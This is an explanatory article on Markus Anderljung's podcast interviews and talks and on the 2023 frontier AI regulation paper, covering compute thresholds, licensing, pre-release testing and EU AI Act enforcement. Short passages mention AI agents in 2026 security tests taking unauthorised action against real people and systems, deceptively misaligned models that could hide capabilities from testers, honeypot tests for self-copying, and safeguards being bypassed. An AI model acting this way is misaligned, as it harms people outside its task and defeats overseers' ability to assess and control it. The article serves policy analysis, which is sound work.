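# Markus Anderljung's interviews and talks on regulating frontier AI

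## Who Markus Anderljung is and where he has set out his views

Markus Anderljung is an AI policy researcher and Director of Policy and Research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that studies how governments and AI companies should manage the arrival of advanced AI. He is known mainly for arguing that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, need their own rules. The argument comes from a July 2023 white paper with 24 authors, and he has explained and defended it in podcast interviews and public webinars.

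Anderljung studied the history and philosophy of science at Cambridge, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed him at length in 2023. At university he became involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with the resources they have. After graduating in 2016 he moved back to Sweden and worked as a management consultant, at EY according to his contributor biography on Lawfare, a law and security site. He then ran Effective Altruism Sweden for about a year before looking for work abroad. In his *Fireside Chat* with Garfinkel, he recalled that AI governance was at the time "part of a broader class of areas that seemed useful", and that he applied to organisations that could use his experience in operations and recruitment, including GovAI.

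He started there as a project manager and later became deputy director, then head of policy. He was still head of policy in January 2024 and had his present title by September. For much of 2022 he was on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates policy across the British government, where he advised on the UK's approach to regulating AI. GovAI's profile *Markus Anderljung* names him as a vice-chair drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The profile describes that work as current, although the European Commission published the finished Code in July 2025. He is also an adjunct fellow of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and a member of an OECD expert group on the future of AI.

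When Anderljung gave the longest of these interviews, in 2023, he had advised one government but had not yet helped write detailed rules for companies. His statements from that year are proposals, so readers can't rely on them to learn what the EU Code contains.

### Interviews and talks, 2020 to 2024

His main recorded appearances are these, in date order.

- About 2020. A fireside chat with Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, on how the two men entered AI governance, how strong the case for the field was and how to find work in it. There is a lightly edited transcript. It has no date, but Anderljung did not know whether GovAI could bring its fellows on site "this summer", and he signed off with "Stay safe, stay sane", which fits the first months of the pandemic.
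- Probably the second half of 2022. An episode of The Inside View, a podcast by Michaël Trazzi. The outline given by Trazzi, in *Markus Anderljung–AI Policy*, runs to about an hour and a half and takes in GovAI's work, EU regulation and listeners' questions. A transcript exists.
- 10 July 2023. A two-hour interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, on how to regulate frontier models and on careers in the field. This is his fullest spoken account, and it has a complete transcript.
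- July 2023. A GovAI webinar on the white paper. As GovAI's *Webinar* describes it, Anderljung and his co-author Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI gave a short summary. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, and Jeremy Howard of the research institute fast.ai then responded, and a discussion followed, part of it about openness. The month comes from GovAI's *AI Governance Seminars*. The event page has no transcript.
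- 26 October 2023. An episode of the ChinaTalk podcast with the economist Anton Korinek, another co-author, dated by CNAS's *Can AI Be Governed?* (2023). The host was Jordan Schneider, who, according to ChinaTalk, "came in as a skeptic". The episode page has audio and no transcript.
- 29 January 2024. A live webinar with Paul Scharre of CNAS under the title "Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", listed in GovAI's *Paul Scharre & Markus Anderljung*. GovAI offers a recording.
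- September 2024. Two episodes of Peter Scott's podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You*. AI and You bills the first as covering GovAI's work, definitions of artificial general intelligence, and monitoring. The subjects announced for the second, AI and You, include ways to verify hardware, companies' safety commitments and the question of who should set standards. The podcast refers listeners to a transcript on its companion blog.

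GovAI's list of his publications includes later papers on third-party audits of frontier AI companies and ways to measure how far AI is automating AI research.

### The doubts of the fireside chat

The fireside chat took place when the field had few policy proposals and some of its members were unsure that it deserved so much attention. Anderljung asked the central question, "How sure are we about this AI stuff?", and Garfinkel answered it, so the scepticism in this part of the transcript is Garfinkel's.

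Garfinkel distinguished two standards of being sure. The stricter one is confidence that AI would still be a top priority for effective altruists if they had all the facts, which he thought was very hard to reach. Climate scientists are uncertain about feedback loops and extreme events, but they have a basic sense of how hot the planet may get and how bad that would be. He saw no such parameters for AI. He compared the position to that of someone in the 1500s who hears a rough description of the internet and imagines very fast carrier pigeons. The weaker standard is confidence that, on present information, a decent share of the movement should be working on AI. Garfinkel was comfortable with that, though he wanted a smaller share than he saw around him. He suggested perhaps one in five of the people fully engaged with the long-term future, and loosely guessed that more than half were already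 thinking about AI.

In his conversation with Garfinkel, Anderljung mostly asked questions and paraphrased, though he replied at one point, "That sounds smaller than I expected." He summarized Garfinkel's case as saying that people who care about the far future should work where they have great leverage over it, and that AI seems one of the best bets. Garfinkel accepted the summary. When Garfinkel described the invention of agriculture as a transition with very mixed results, Anderljung added that the bad consequences of such transitions had been permanent and structural, such as slavery becoming more economically viable. These remarks show that he took the long view seriously, but leave unclear how many of Garfinkel's doubts he shared.

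Garfinkel also complained that little of the case for working on AI risk had been written up properly. Much of it existed only as short blog posts, and newcomers tended to assume that insiders had a fuller, unpublished account. Anderljung described a similar gap on the policy side when he discussed GovAI. He said AI governance was potentially "everything required to make AI go well that isn't technical AI safety", a field that stretches from economics to law. He wanted GovAI to have reasonably solid answers within a few years for, say, a company asking what its publication norms should be or how to hold itself to its announced principles, but said, "I don't think we have that yet."

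The field was also tiny. GovAI's three-month fellowship took ten people a year, and Anderljung estimated that there were probably fewer than a dozen comparable junior roles a year elsewhere. He advised people who wanted to join to try a small piece of research first, and to read the existing work critically, because its authors "aren't oracles".

### Measures that make sense under several worldviews

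Anderljung told Trazzi on The Inside View that estimates of when, or whether, AI will reach human level differ widely. This makes it difficult to push through a measure justified only by the possibility that extremely powerful systems will arrive in the next twenty years or so. He preferred measures that are "robust to worldviews", meaning that people with quite different expectations can each find a reason to support them.

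Anderljung recommended that people trying to change what an AI company does start with a harm that AI systems cause today, or a problem the company will soon face, and then look for a solution that also prepares the company and the wider world for more advanced systems. His reason was partly tactical, since a present-day problem attracts a larger coalition inside and outside the company than a forecast does.

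Two of the ideas he thought worth exploring illustrate this approach. One was a ladder of responsibilities, in which developers that use more computing power take on more duties. The other was external scrutiny of the most powerful or influential models, without requiring companies to give the model itself to many outsiders. He doubted that Facebook would ever give everyone its newsfeed algorithm, so companies would need some incentive to accept such a scheme. Critics of today's social media and people worried about far more capable systems could both want this kind of scrutiny.

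The advice works less well for measures whose benefits depend on one particular forecast. Requiring government approval before training a model burdens developers immediately, but most of the benefit comes only if such models turn out to be dangerous. People who doubt that forecast have little reason to agree to the requirement. The 2023 white paper partly addresses their objection by suggesting that versions of its safety standards could also apply to existing models and by calling for urgent action on the risks of current systems. But its main argument depends on what the next generation of models might be able to do.

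### The white paper and the interview about it

In July 2023, Rodriguez asked Anderljung whether AI governance still lacked a policy agenda that was ready to put into practice, and he answered that this was much less true than before. More people were working on the problem, he said, and the trend towards ever larger training runs had shown which systems to watch and which handful of companies would build them. Governments and companies had also begun to act, so researchers could ask what a good version of a planned measure would look like instead of considering every possible measure. After the release of ChatGPT, public concern had grown more than he expected. The commercial race had too, above all between Google and Microsoft, and he considered this the main negative development. When Rodriguez asked what governments should do most urgently, he named proper regulation of frontier models,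 especially the next generation and perhaps the one after it.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues present the proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which CNAS posted on 6 July, four days before the interview came out. The paper describes three difficulties that distinguish frontier models, proposes ways, including licences, for governments to set standards, gain information and secure compliance, and ends with an initial set of safety standards.

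Anderljung told Rodriguez that he would mostly summarise the paper but would also add his own opinions and say "things that other authors will disagree with". The interview is therefore an unreliable record of the group's views, and a statement that appears only there is best read as Anderljung's own. The paper is an imperfect record too, since it states that being listed as an author does not imply that the person or their employer agrees with every claim.

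He also spoke of 26 authors, but the paper lists 24, six of them lead authors. The other 18 made contributions ranging from writing and research to detailed feedback and taking part in a workshop on a draft. Anderljung is among those credited with writing, research, convening and setting the paper's direction, and he and Korinek are the corresponding authors. Eight of the 24 give an AI company or its research arm as an affiliation (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft or Cohere For AI). This is evidence that people in the industry to be regulated considered the proposals, but weaker evidence that the proposals had independent support.

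### What counts as a frontier model

In conversation, Anderljung describes frontier models as very broadly capable systems that can often do things other systems cannot. The definition in his paper with colleagues also includes potential danger. There, a frontier model is a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological weapon, or evading human control through deception. Developers train foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks.

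The word "could" is important because the authors did not think that the models on the market in mid-2023 had yet shown capabilities this severe. They argued that regulators should still assume that the next generation might, because nobody could reliably predict when such capabilities would appear and many of the proposed precautions have to begin before anyone knows whether a model has them. The definition leaves out narrow systems, even harmful ones. A program built solely to find toxic molecules, for example, poses dangers that its makers can foresee, and the authors would cover it with more targeted law.

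A model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. If this year's best model is dangerous, an equally capable model will still be dangerous in three years, when it is no longer near the frontier. Anderljung and his co-authors anticipate this problem, and expect that regulators will eventually learn which training runs are likely to produce dangerous capabilities, including runs that do not advance the state of the art. They also concede that their definition is not precise enough to write into law.

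Regulators need a way to identify these models before they exist, and Anderljung's measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. He gave Rodriguez a figure of at least 10^26 FLOP, more than most systems of the day had used. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips working together would need just under four months. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed.) Compute is only a proxy for ability, and both Anderljung and the paper say that data and algorithms matter too. Its advantage is that a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test.

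Training produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model responds to what a user types. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, or it can publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Anderljung usually calls such models "open source", and the paper applies that term to any model its developer makes freely available online, even under a licence that restricts its use. Many programmers would object, since "open source" normally rules out such restrictions in software.

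## Deciding whether frontier models need rules of their own

A regulator who can pick out the frontier models still has to decide whether to treat them differently from other software. The case that Anderljung made to 80,000 Hours comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. If competition alone decides what companies build and release, they will put speed ahead of care.
2. A small number of models, the most capable ones, will carry much of the risk from AI.
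3. Governments will regulate particular uses of AI anyway, but those rules will miss new capabilities at the frontier.
4. Developers may not know what a model can do, cannot fully control it after release, and cannot take it back once it has spread.
5. Frontier models therefore need rules of their own, which must apply before anyone uses the model.

### What competition rewards

In Anderljung's view, competition narrows the choices open to the competitors, and whether that does harm depends on what it takes to win. He suggested that the Industrial Revolution turned out well because a state that wanted to keep up probably had to educate its people, give them jobs and let women vote. With AI, he expects the rewards to go to those who develop new systems fastest, even without quite knowing what the systems will do, and who hand over the most tasks to them. He worried most about competition between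 states, because they have no higher authority to appeal to.

On The Inside View, Anderljung described how distrust adds to the competitive pressure. A developer that expects a rival to act irresponsibly, or to use a powerful system for bad ends, is more likely to accept some loss of safety to build such a system first. Common rules would reduce that temptation, but only if the rival has to obey them too, so an American law does little to reassure an American company about a Chinese one.

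The historical comparison is weak. Britain did not give women the vote on the same terms as men until 1928, long after it industrialised, so competition between states can be only part of the explanation. When Rodriguez asked why AI should be different, Anderljung began, "To some extent we don't know." But his claim about companies does not depend on the history, because a company that delays a release to run more tests can lose customers to one that doesn't.

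### Why rules about uses might not be enough

Anderljung expected a few models to be far ahead of the rest and much of the AI industry to build products on them. He added that this "might turn out to be wrong". If he is right, a fault in one model can reach many products, and a regulator can deal with a handful of developers instead of every user.

He also expected legislators to write, without prompting, the familiar type of rule that sets requirements for anyone who uses AI for a given task in a given field. Such rules work on hospitals, banks and power companies, which a regulator can find and inspect. Anderljung and colleagues argue that the rules work much less well on criminals and hostile governments, who may get access to the same general-purpose model.

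Jeremy Howard, who responded to the paper at GovAI's webinar, would regulate uses instead. Anderljung wants rules about uses as well, so the two disagree less than it seems. He and Korinek accept in a January 2024 Lawfare article that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal, and that rules applied close to the point of harm can deal with much of the problem. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous pathogens whether or not the customer used AI. The case for also regulating the models depends on harms that such defences would fail to stop.

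### Skills that arrive by surprise

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Developers measure its errors with a number called the loss. As they add computing power, data and parameters, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, so they can forecast it for a model they haven't trained yet. But people care about whether the model can do particular tasks, and the loss is a poor guide to that because it averages over all the text. Multiplication problems make up a tiny share of the text, so a model can go from failing at multiplication to mastering it while the average hardly changes.

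Anderljung's own example was arithmetic. Language models were very bad at multiplying two three-digit numbers until, at a certain point, their scores rose steeply. He explained that the usual intuition is that a model begins by guessing. It may learn that the sum of two four-digit numbers has four or five digits, then fill in digits more or less at random, producing answers that look plausible but are wrong. Only a few methods solve such problems reliably, and once the model learns one, it does reasonably well.

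Other surprises come from models that already exist. Anderljung described a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but language models, like people, tended to answer ten. The same models did better when the user asked them to reason step by step. According to Anderljung and Korinek, researchers had access to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for nine months before anyone discovered how well this worked.

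Post-deployment enhancements include step-by-step prompting and giving a model a calculator or a search engine. Anderljung also talked about early attempts to turn GPT-4 into an agent by having it set its own sub-goals and criticise its plans. In mid-2023 these agents became confused and got stuck in loops. He expected later agents to work, and they now do.

### Whether sudden emergence is an artefact of scoring

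Some researchers argue that sudden emergence is a "mirage" produced by the way people score the tests. A test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for a near miss. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right independently with probability *p*. Its chance of getting the whole number right is *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance goes from about 3% to 17% to 59%, so the score seems to jump even though the underlying skill has grown evenly.

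Anderljung and colleagues give two replies in an appendix. First, the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters, because people want to know how often a self-driving car crashes or whether the answer to a sum is correct. Second, even if some smoother measure would have predicted the jump, people may not know beforehand which one to use. A wrong answer might be scored as nearly right because it is numerically close or because the model made only one mistake in its working, and the two ways of scoring can lead to different forecasts.

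If the critics are right, developers could get more warning by tracking partial progress, and a regulator could ask them to do so. The case for frontier rules would still hold, because it depends only on the weaker claim that developers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous skill will arrive or tell whether they have found all the skills of a finished model. The delay in discovering step-by-step prompting, for example, had nothing to do with scoring.

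Recent forecasts of hacking ability support the weaker claim, since they got the direction of progress right but underestimated its speed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a fairly smooth measure based on the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, where a task's length is the time it takes a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then exceeded that trend as well.

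### Accidents and misuse

The deployment problem begins with accidents, in which a model uses a dangerous capability when nobody intended it to. These can happen because developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want a model to do, and harder to make sure that it does it. Anderljung also raised the possibility of a deceptively misaligned model, which pursues aims its developers did not choose and hides the fact.

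Misuse is difficult to stop because the same output can be harmless or harmful. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting, which can help a company write internal messages or a propagandist write disinformation. The developer often can't tell which of them is asking. It also can't design a specific safeguard against a capability it doesn't know the model has.

Safeguards have improved since 2023 but are still not reliable. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, and MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that there were still ways around the safeguards of every one. OpenAI found that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests were deliberate attempts to defeat the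 model's training, so the results don't show how often it fails in ordinary use. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky.

Accidents have already happened during testing. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Rules that applied only from release would have come too late for any such accident involving an unreleased model.

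### How models spread

Building a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost very little by comparison. Far more people can therefore afford to misuse such a model than to build one. Anderljung and colleagues describe three ways these people can get access to its capabilities.

- **Open release.** People who download an open-weight model can undo its safety training: Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which this took less than $200 worth of technical resources for one of Meta's models.
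- **Replication.** Another developer can train a model that is just as good. DeepMind developed one that outperformed GPT-3 on many tests about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.
- **Theft.** In 2023 Anderljung knew of no stolen models, but he expected more attempts as models became more valuable. A thief can also strike before release. The nearest case in the paper is a leak: Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them online.

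The paper warns that its cases may not be typical. In one, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT, and their model fell short of the original. The paper also describes open release as generally an important public good, but raises the concern that nobody understands frontier models well enough to know which ones are safe to release this way.

Leading companies can match each other's capabilities very quickly. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made a large advance in simulated cyberattacks, and within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level. According to The Decoder, AISI explains such skills as a by-product of general gains in reasoning, coding and autonomy. If so, holding back one company's model will not contain a capability for long, and rules would have to cover every company close to the frontier.

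### How the three problems combine

Anderljung fears that users could discover a dangerous capability in a model some months after its developer has published the weights. The developer would have tested the model and added safeguards against the dangers it found, but those safeguards would not be designed for a capability the tests missed. By then, nobody could recall the copies on computers around the world.

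He compared this with a proposal for a public database of pathogens that might cause the next pandemic. The database could help people prepare, but he thought it better to check first that defences existed, because "once you've put it up on the internet, then there's no taking it back". For the same reason, he wants regulation to begin before someone uses a model to do harm.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models. A company that keeps the weights private can restrict or withdraw the model when it learns something new, as long as nobody has stolen a copy. For closed models, close monitoring after release can partly replace the checks Anderljung wants before release.

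### What tests found in 2026

For cyberattacks, the paper's 2023 judgement that no model on the market was yet dangerous enough to meet its definition is out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

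| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer". But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the models are able to do, which is more than a member of the public could get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

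Developers and testers found much of this before release. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" on the company's own scale, the level for models that can attack many well-defended real systems without human help. According to Constantin, AISI tested Astra between 10 and 13 November, also before its release. This is evidence that some dangerous capabilities can be detected before the public has access to a model, and it supports requiring such tests. The timing also fits Anderljung's worry about speed. OpenAI launched Astra within about a week of the end of AISI's testing, and AISI published its results on 1 December, when the model was already on sale.

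A reassuring test result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI later found that the same model got through a hardened network in every completed run. The two tests used different targets, so they don't contradict each other, but someone who read only Irregular's assessment could have underestimated the model. AISI has also found that agents score higher when testers let them use more computing power.

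The evidence for dangerous capabilities is now much stronger than the evidence for the severe harm that Anderljung wants to prevent. In September 2026 Martin reported that software makers had been issuing security patches at record rates, but that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had followed. Safeguards and patches may be working, or attackers may be slow to adopt the new tools.

### Whether a few models still carry most of the risk

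Frontier models need rules of their own for the newest capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to get through a network that its successor got through every time, so models can gain a capability within one generation. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability.

The concentration may not last long for any given capability. Open-weight models have recently been only months behind the frontier on AISI's cyber tests, though AISI cautions that this gap doesn't predict whether they will match the latest jumps. Anderljung and Korinek acknowledged in 2024 that regulators might have to focus more on how people use AI if smaller, possibly open models came to dominate.

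Serious harm can also come from models that were never near the frontier. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours about a Belgian man who died by suicide after many conversations with a chatbot built on an open model. He thought the chatbot had probably played some part, though the case was not entirely clear. Rules for the most capable models would not have covered the chatbot.

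## Designing and enforcing the rules

The regime Anderljung described to 80,000 Hours starts with a company's plan for a training run, because the rules have to apply before anyone uses the model. It also needs safety standards, a part of government that knows what the companies are building, and a way to make them comply.

### Which training runs the rules would cover

Anderljung's main test is a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, with data and new algorithms as further signs. In their joint work, he and his colleagues are more tentative about the number, giving it as an example and making no definite recommendation.

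They estimated that a run of this size would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. A company that can pay for such a run can probably afford the safety work too, and a clear exemption below the threshold would spare universities and small developers.

A fixed compute threshold has weaknesses, though. Algorithms improve, so the same compute produces a more capable model each year, and the paper suggests lowering the threshold over time by a formula. Someone could also download an open-weight model from just below the threshold and train it until the total compute passes 10^26 operations. One possible answer in the paper is to set minimal requirements for the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, which would remove part of the exemption for models under it.

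Some of the authors preferred to define frontier development as any attempt to create new, broad capabilities. A regulator could then cover a project without first judging whether its result might be dangerous.

### Standards and visibility

A law usually sets a requirement in general terms, and a safety standard defines what those terms mean in practice. Anderljung's example was a draft of the EU's AI Act that required "sufficiently representative" data. The meaning of "sufficiently" depends on the system's purpose. Legislators can't settle that for every product, but technical experts can, and they can revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. Industries often write standards before any law exists and follow them voluntarily because customers care.

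The paper recommends that consumer representatives and academics help write the standards, alongside AI researchers and experts in ethics and safety. It also acknowledges that in 2023 nobody had a robust set of tests for the dangers the standards were meant to address.

To gain visibility into AI development, the government could start by inviting developers to share what they plan to build and release. The paper also suggests compulsory reporting, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. These measures would give officials commercially and militarily sensitive information, so they would have to collect only what they need and guard it well.

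### Mandates or licences

Under an ordinary mandate, the law requires companies to meet the standards, and a regulator punishes those that don't. The regulator can name offenders publicly, fine them or, in the worst cases, bar them from the market. Most industries are regulated this way. The drawback is that punishment comes after the breach, which is too late if a company has already published the weights of a dangerous model.

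Licensing requires companies to pass a check in advance. Anderljung compared it to the approval a manufacturer needs before a new aircraft can carry passengers, where the company submits its evidence and the regulator can send in independent experts to verify it. His preferred regime would require one licence for being a frontier developer and another for deploying each frontier model. He would "probably" also require one for each new training run. He thought the workload would be manageable because companies were releasing fewer than a dozen such systems a year.

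The paper gives reasons to start regulating before deployment, including that a model could be stolen and that a company may use it internally for months, so that development and deployment overlap. A developer's licence could require good security, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each training run. The accidents during safety testing in 2026 strengthen the case for early regulation.

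Anderljung said he was "pretty confident" about the regime and his co-authors were "a little bit less certain". Their paper presents licensing as one option, justified only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It adds that licences might have been excessive for the models of 2023.

Anderljung accepted that the plan sounds intense to anyone who thinks of AI as software, but he pointed out that in some large banks an official from the regulator works on site and sits in on certain meetings. Aviation and banking regulators have detailed requirements to check against, whereas for frontier AI, he said, "to some extent we just don't know what the requirements should be". Until better tests exist, an official deciding on a licence would have to rely heavily on judgement.

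### The four duties

The standards would give developers four duties, whether a mandate or a licence enforced them.

The developer would first assess the model's risks, testing what dangerous things it can do and how reliably it does what people intend. The paper recommends testing both during and after training. It also recommends judging danger against what people could do without the model, so instructions that anyone can already find would add little to the assessed risk.

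Outsiders would then examine the model and the assessment. Anderljung wanted them involved partly for their expertise, because finding out what a model can do takes creativity, and partly because he thought these decisions were too important to leave to the developer. He said about 50 outside testers had worked on GPT-4 over six months, and he expected that level of effort to be "woefully inadequate" for more capable systems.

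The third duty is to let the results decide whether and how to release the model. The paper sketches four levels:

| Result of the assessment | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some harder ones | No extra restrictions from frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on who gets the weights |
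| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
| Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably control | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; protection against theft and possibly deletion |

Finally, the developer would keep monitoring the model after release, because post-deployment enhancements can move it to a different level. The paper suggests a lighter risk assessment about every three months and before any large update. Anderljung also wanted regulators to follow how people use models, for example by reading forums where criminals exchange advice. The developer must be able to withdraw the model quickly, so in practice it can't publish the weights until doing so seems safe enough.

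### What a test can't prove

If testers try hard to make a model do something dangerous and fail, they have some evidence that it can't, but not proof, because a different prompt or tool might have worked. Anderljung compared this to Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers test a claim by trying to refute it. AISI found that agents score higher with more computing power, so testers with little of it may miss an ability that an attacker with more would find.

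Regulators can't demand proof of safety, because no model would pass. But if they accept any test that finds no danger, companies benefit from weak testing. The standard has to specify how much effort goes into testing, including who does it, for how long and with what tools.

A deceptively misaligned model would be a worse problem, because it would have a reason to hide what it could do if it recognised a test. One response is a honeypot, a fake opportunity to misbehave. Testers might tell a model that a certain command will copy it to another computer, then see whether it uses the command. Rodriguez objected that this means trying to outsmart the model, which will get harder, and Anderljung said he shared that worry. He thought honeypots would have to be combined with more careful training and with interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model.

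These limits bear on how outsiders can examine a model without the company handing it over, a question he had raised on The Inside View. For most tests, they can send requests to a model on the company's computers, provided they have enough time and access to the tools that customers will have. The paper recommends both. Interpretability work needs access to the model's internals, so testers might have to do it on the company's premises, like the officials who work inside banks. The company would keep the weights, but it would also control the test conditions, so a regulator would need the power to overrule it.

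### A hypothetical run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP

In this example, the company and all the numbers except the 10^26 threshold are invented. The company holds a developer's licence and plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which will take just under four months on 30,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second.

The company tells the regulator what compute, data and algorithms it will use and what small trial versions of the model can do. If the law requires a licence for each training run, the company applies for one at this stage.

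The regulator then checks the size of the jump. Anderljung suggested that a developer may train a model at most a set number of times bigger than the last one shown to be sufficiently safe. Suppose that last model used 10^26 FLOP and the limit is five times. The new run uses three times as much compute, but under the paper's proposal, better algorithms would also count. If the new algorithms get 1.5 times as much out of each operation, the effective jump is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, so the run can go ahead. If they get twice as much, the jump is 6, and the developer must either cut the run to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP or first show that an intermediate model is safe.

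Halfway through training, the company tests a saved copy and finds nothing alarming. After training, outside testers discover that the model can predict which changes would let a virus escape a vaccine. It can also help design vaccines, so it belongs on the third level of the table. The company applies for a deployment licence with a plan to keep the weights private, check the identity of customers who want the biology functions, and block dangerous requests. The outside testers try to get around the blocks, the company fixes the weaknesses they find, and the regulator approves the release.

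Three months later, a repeat assessment shows that a new laboratory tool makes the model much more useful for designing viruses. The company switches off the biology functions while it works on new safeguards. If it can't make them reliable, it has to withdraw the model.

The cap is only as reliable as the finding that the previous model was safe. If the testers missed something in that model, the regulator would be allowing the next jump on the basis of a mistaken finding.

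### Finding those who ignore the rules

Anderljung expected little trouble from licensed companies, which are few, well known and probably willing to obey the law. He worried more about unlicensed developers and proposed several ways to find them.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could check that any very large customer either has a licence or is doing work that doesn't need one. Businesses that build on AI models could report which ones they use. Developers could mark licensed models by repeating an odd sentence many times in the training data. Anderljung's example was "Markus Anderljung is a leprechaun from Wales". An inspector who found an unfamiliar model could type the first words and see whether it completed the sentence.

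Each method has a gap. Cloud checks miss developers that own their chips, and criminals won't report which model they use. Someone who learned the secret sentence could add it to an unlicensed model. The methods would probably work better against a company selling an unlicensed product than against a government or criminal group that kept its model private.

### How far one country's rules would reach

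Anderljung preferred rules that cover any model a company offers on a country's market. Companies can't easily give up customers in the United States or the EU, so they have a strong reason to comply. He thought a rule covering every model trained in a country's data centres would be "pretty bad". Training doesn't have to take place near the customers, so a company could do it abroad.

One jurisdiction's rules can also change products elsewhere. When California set strict emissions limits for cars, manufacturers found it inconvenient to run separate production lines, and the limits spread to other parts of the United States. Anderljung and Charlotte Siegmann wrote a report on whether the EU's AI Act would have a similar effect, and in 2023 he said it "probably" would.

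Whether a European rule changes models sold elsewhere depends on how early in production it applies. If the rule requires training a model differently from the start, a company is reasonably likely to train one compliant model and sell it everywhere. If the company can comply by adjusting a finished model with some tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, it can make a European version and leave the others unchanged. Similarly, a developer that runs a safety test to comply with European rules learns something about the model that applies wherever it is sold, but could limit the resulting safeguards to Europe.

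### The EU's rules since August 2026

The EU has chosen mandates rather than licences. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Anderljung's figure. The run in the example would use 30 times the EU threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

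The Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies may meet these duties in other ways. Anderljung helped draft the Code, but that doesn't show which provisions were his ideas. The compute threshold comes from the Act rather than the Code.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also evaluate a model before release (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), but a company doesn't need its approval to launch one. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

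The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions, and that the office also opened a channel for whistleblowers. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. These subjects overlap closely with the duties in the 2023 paper.

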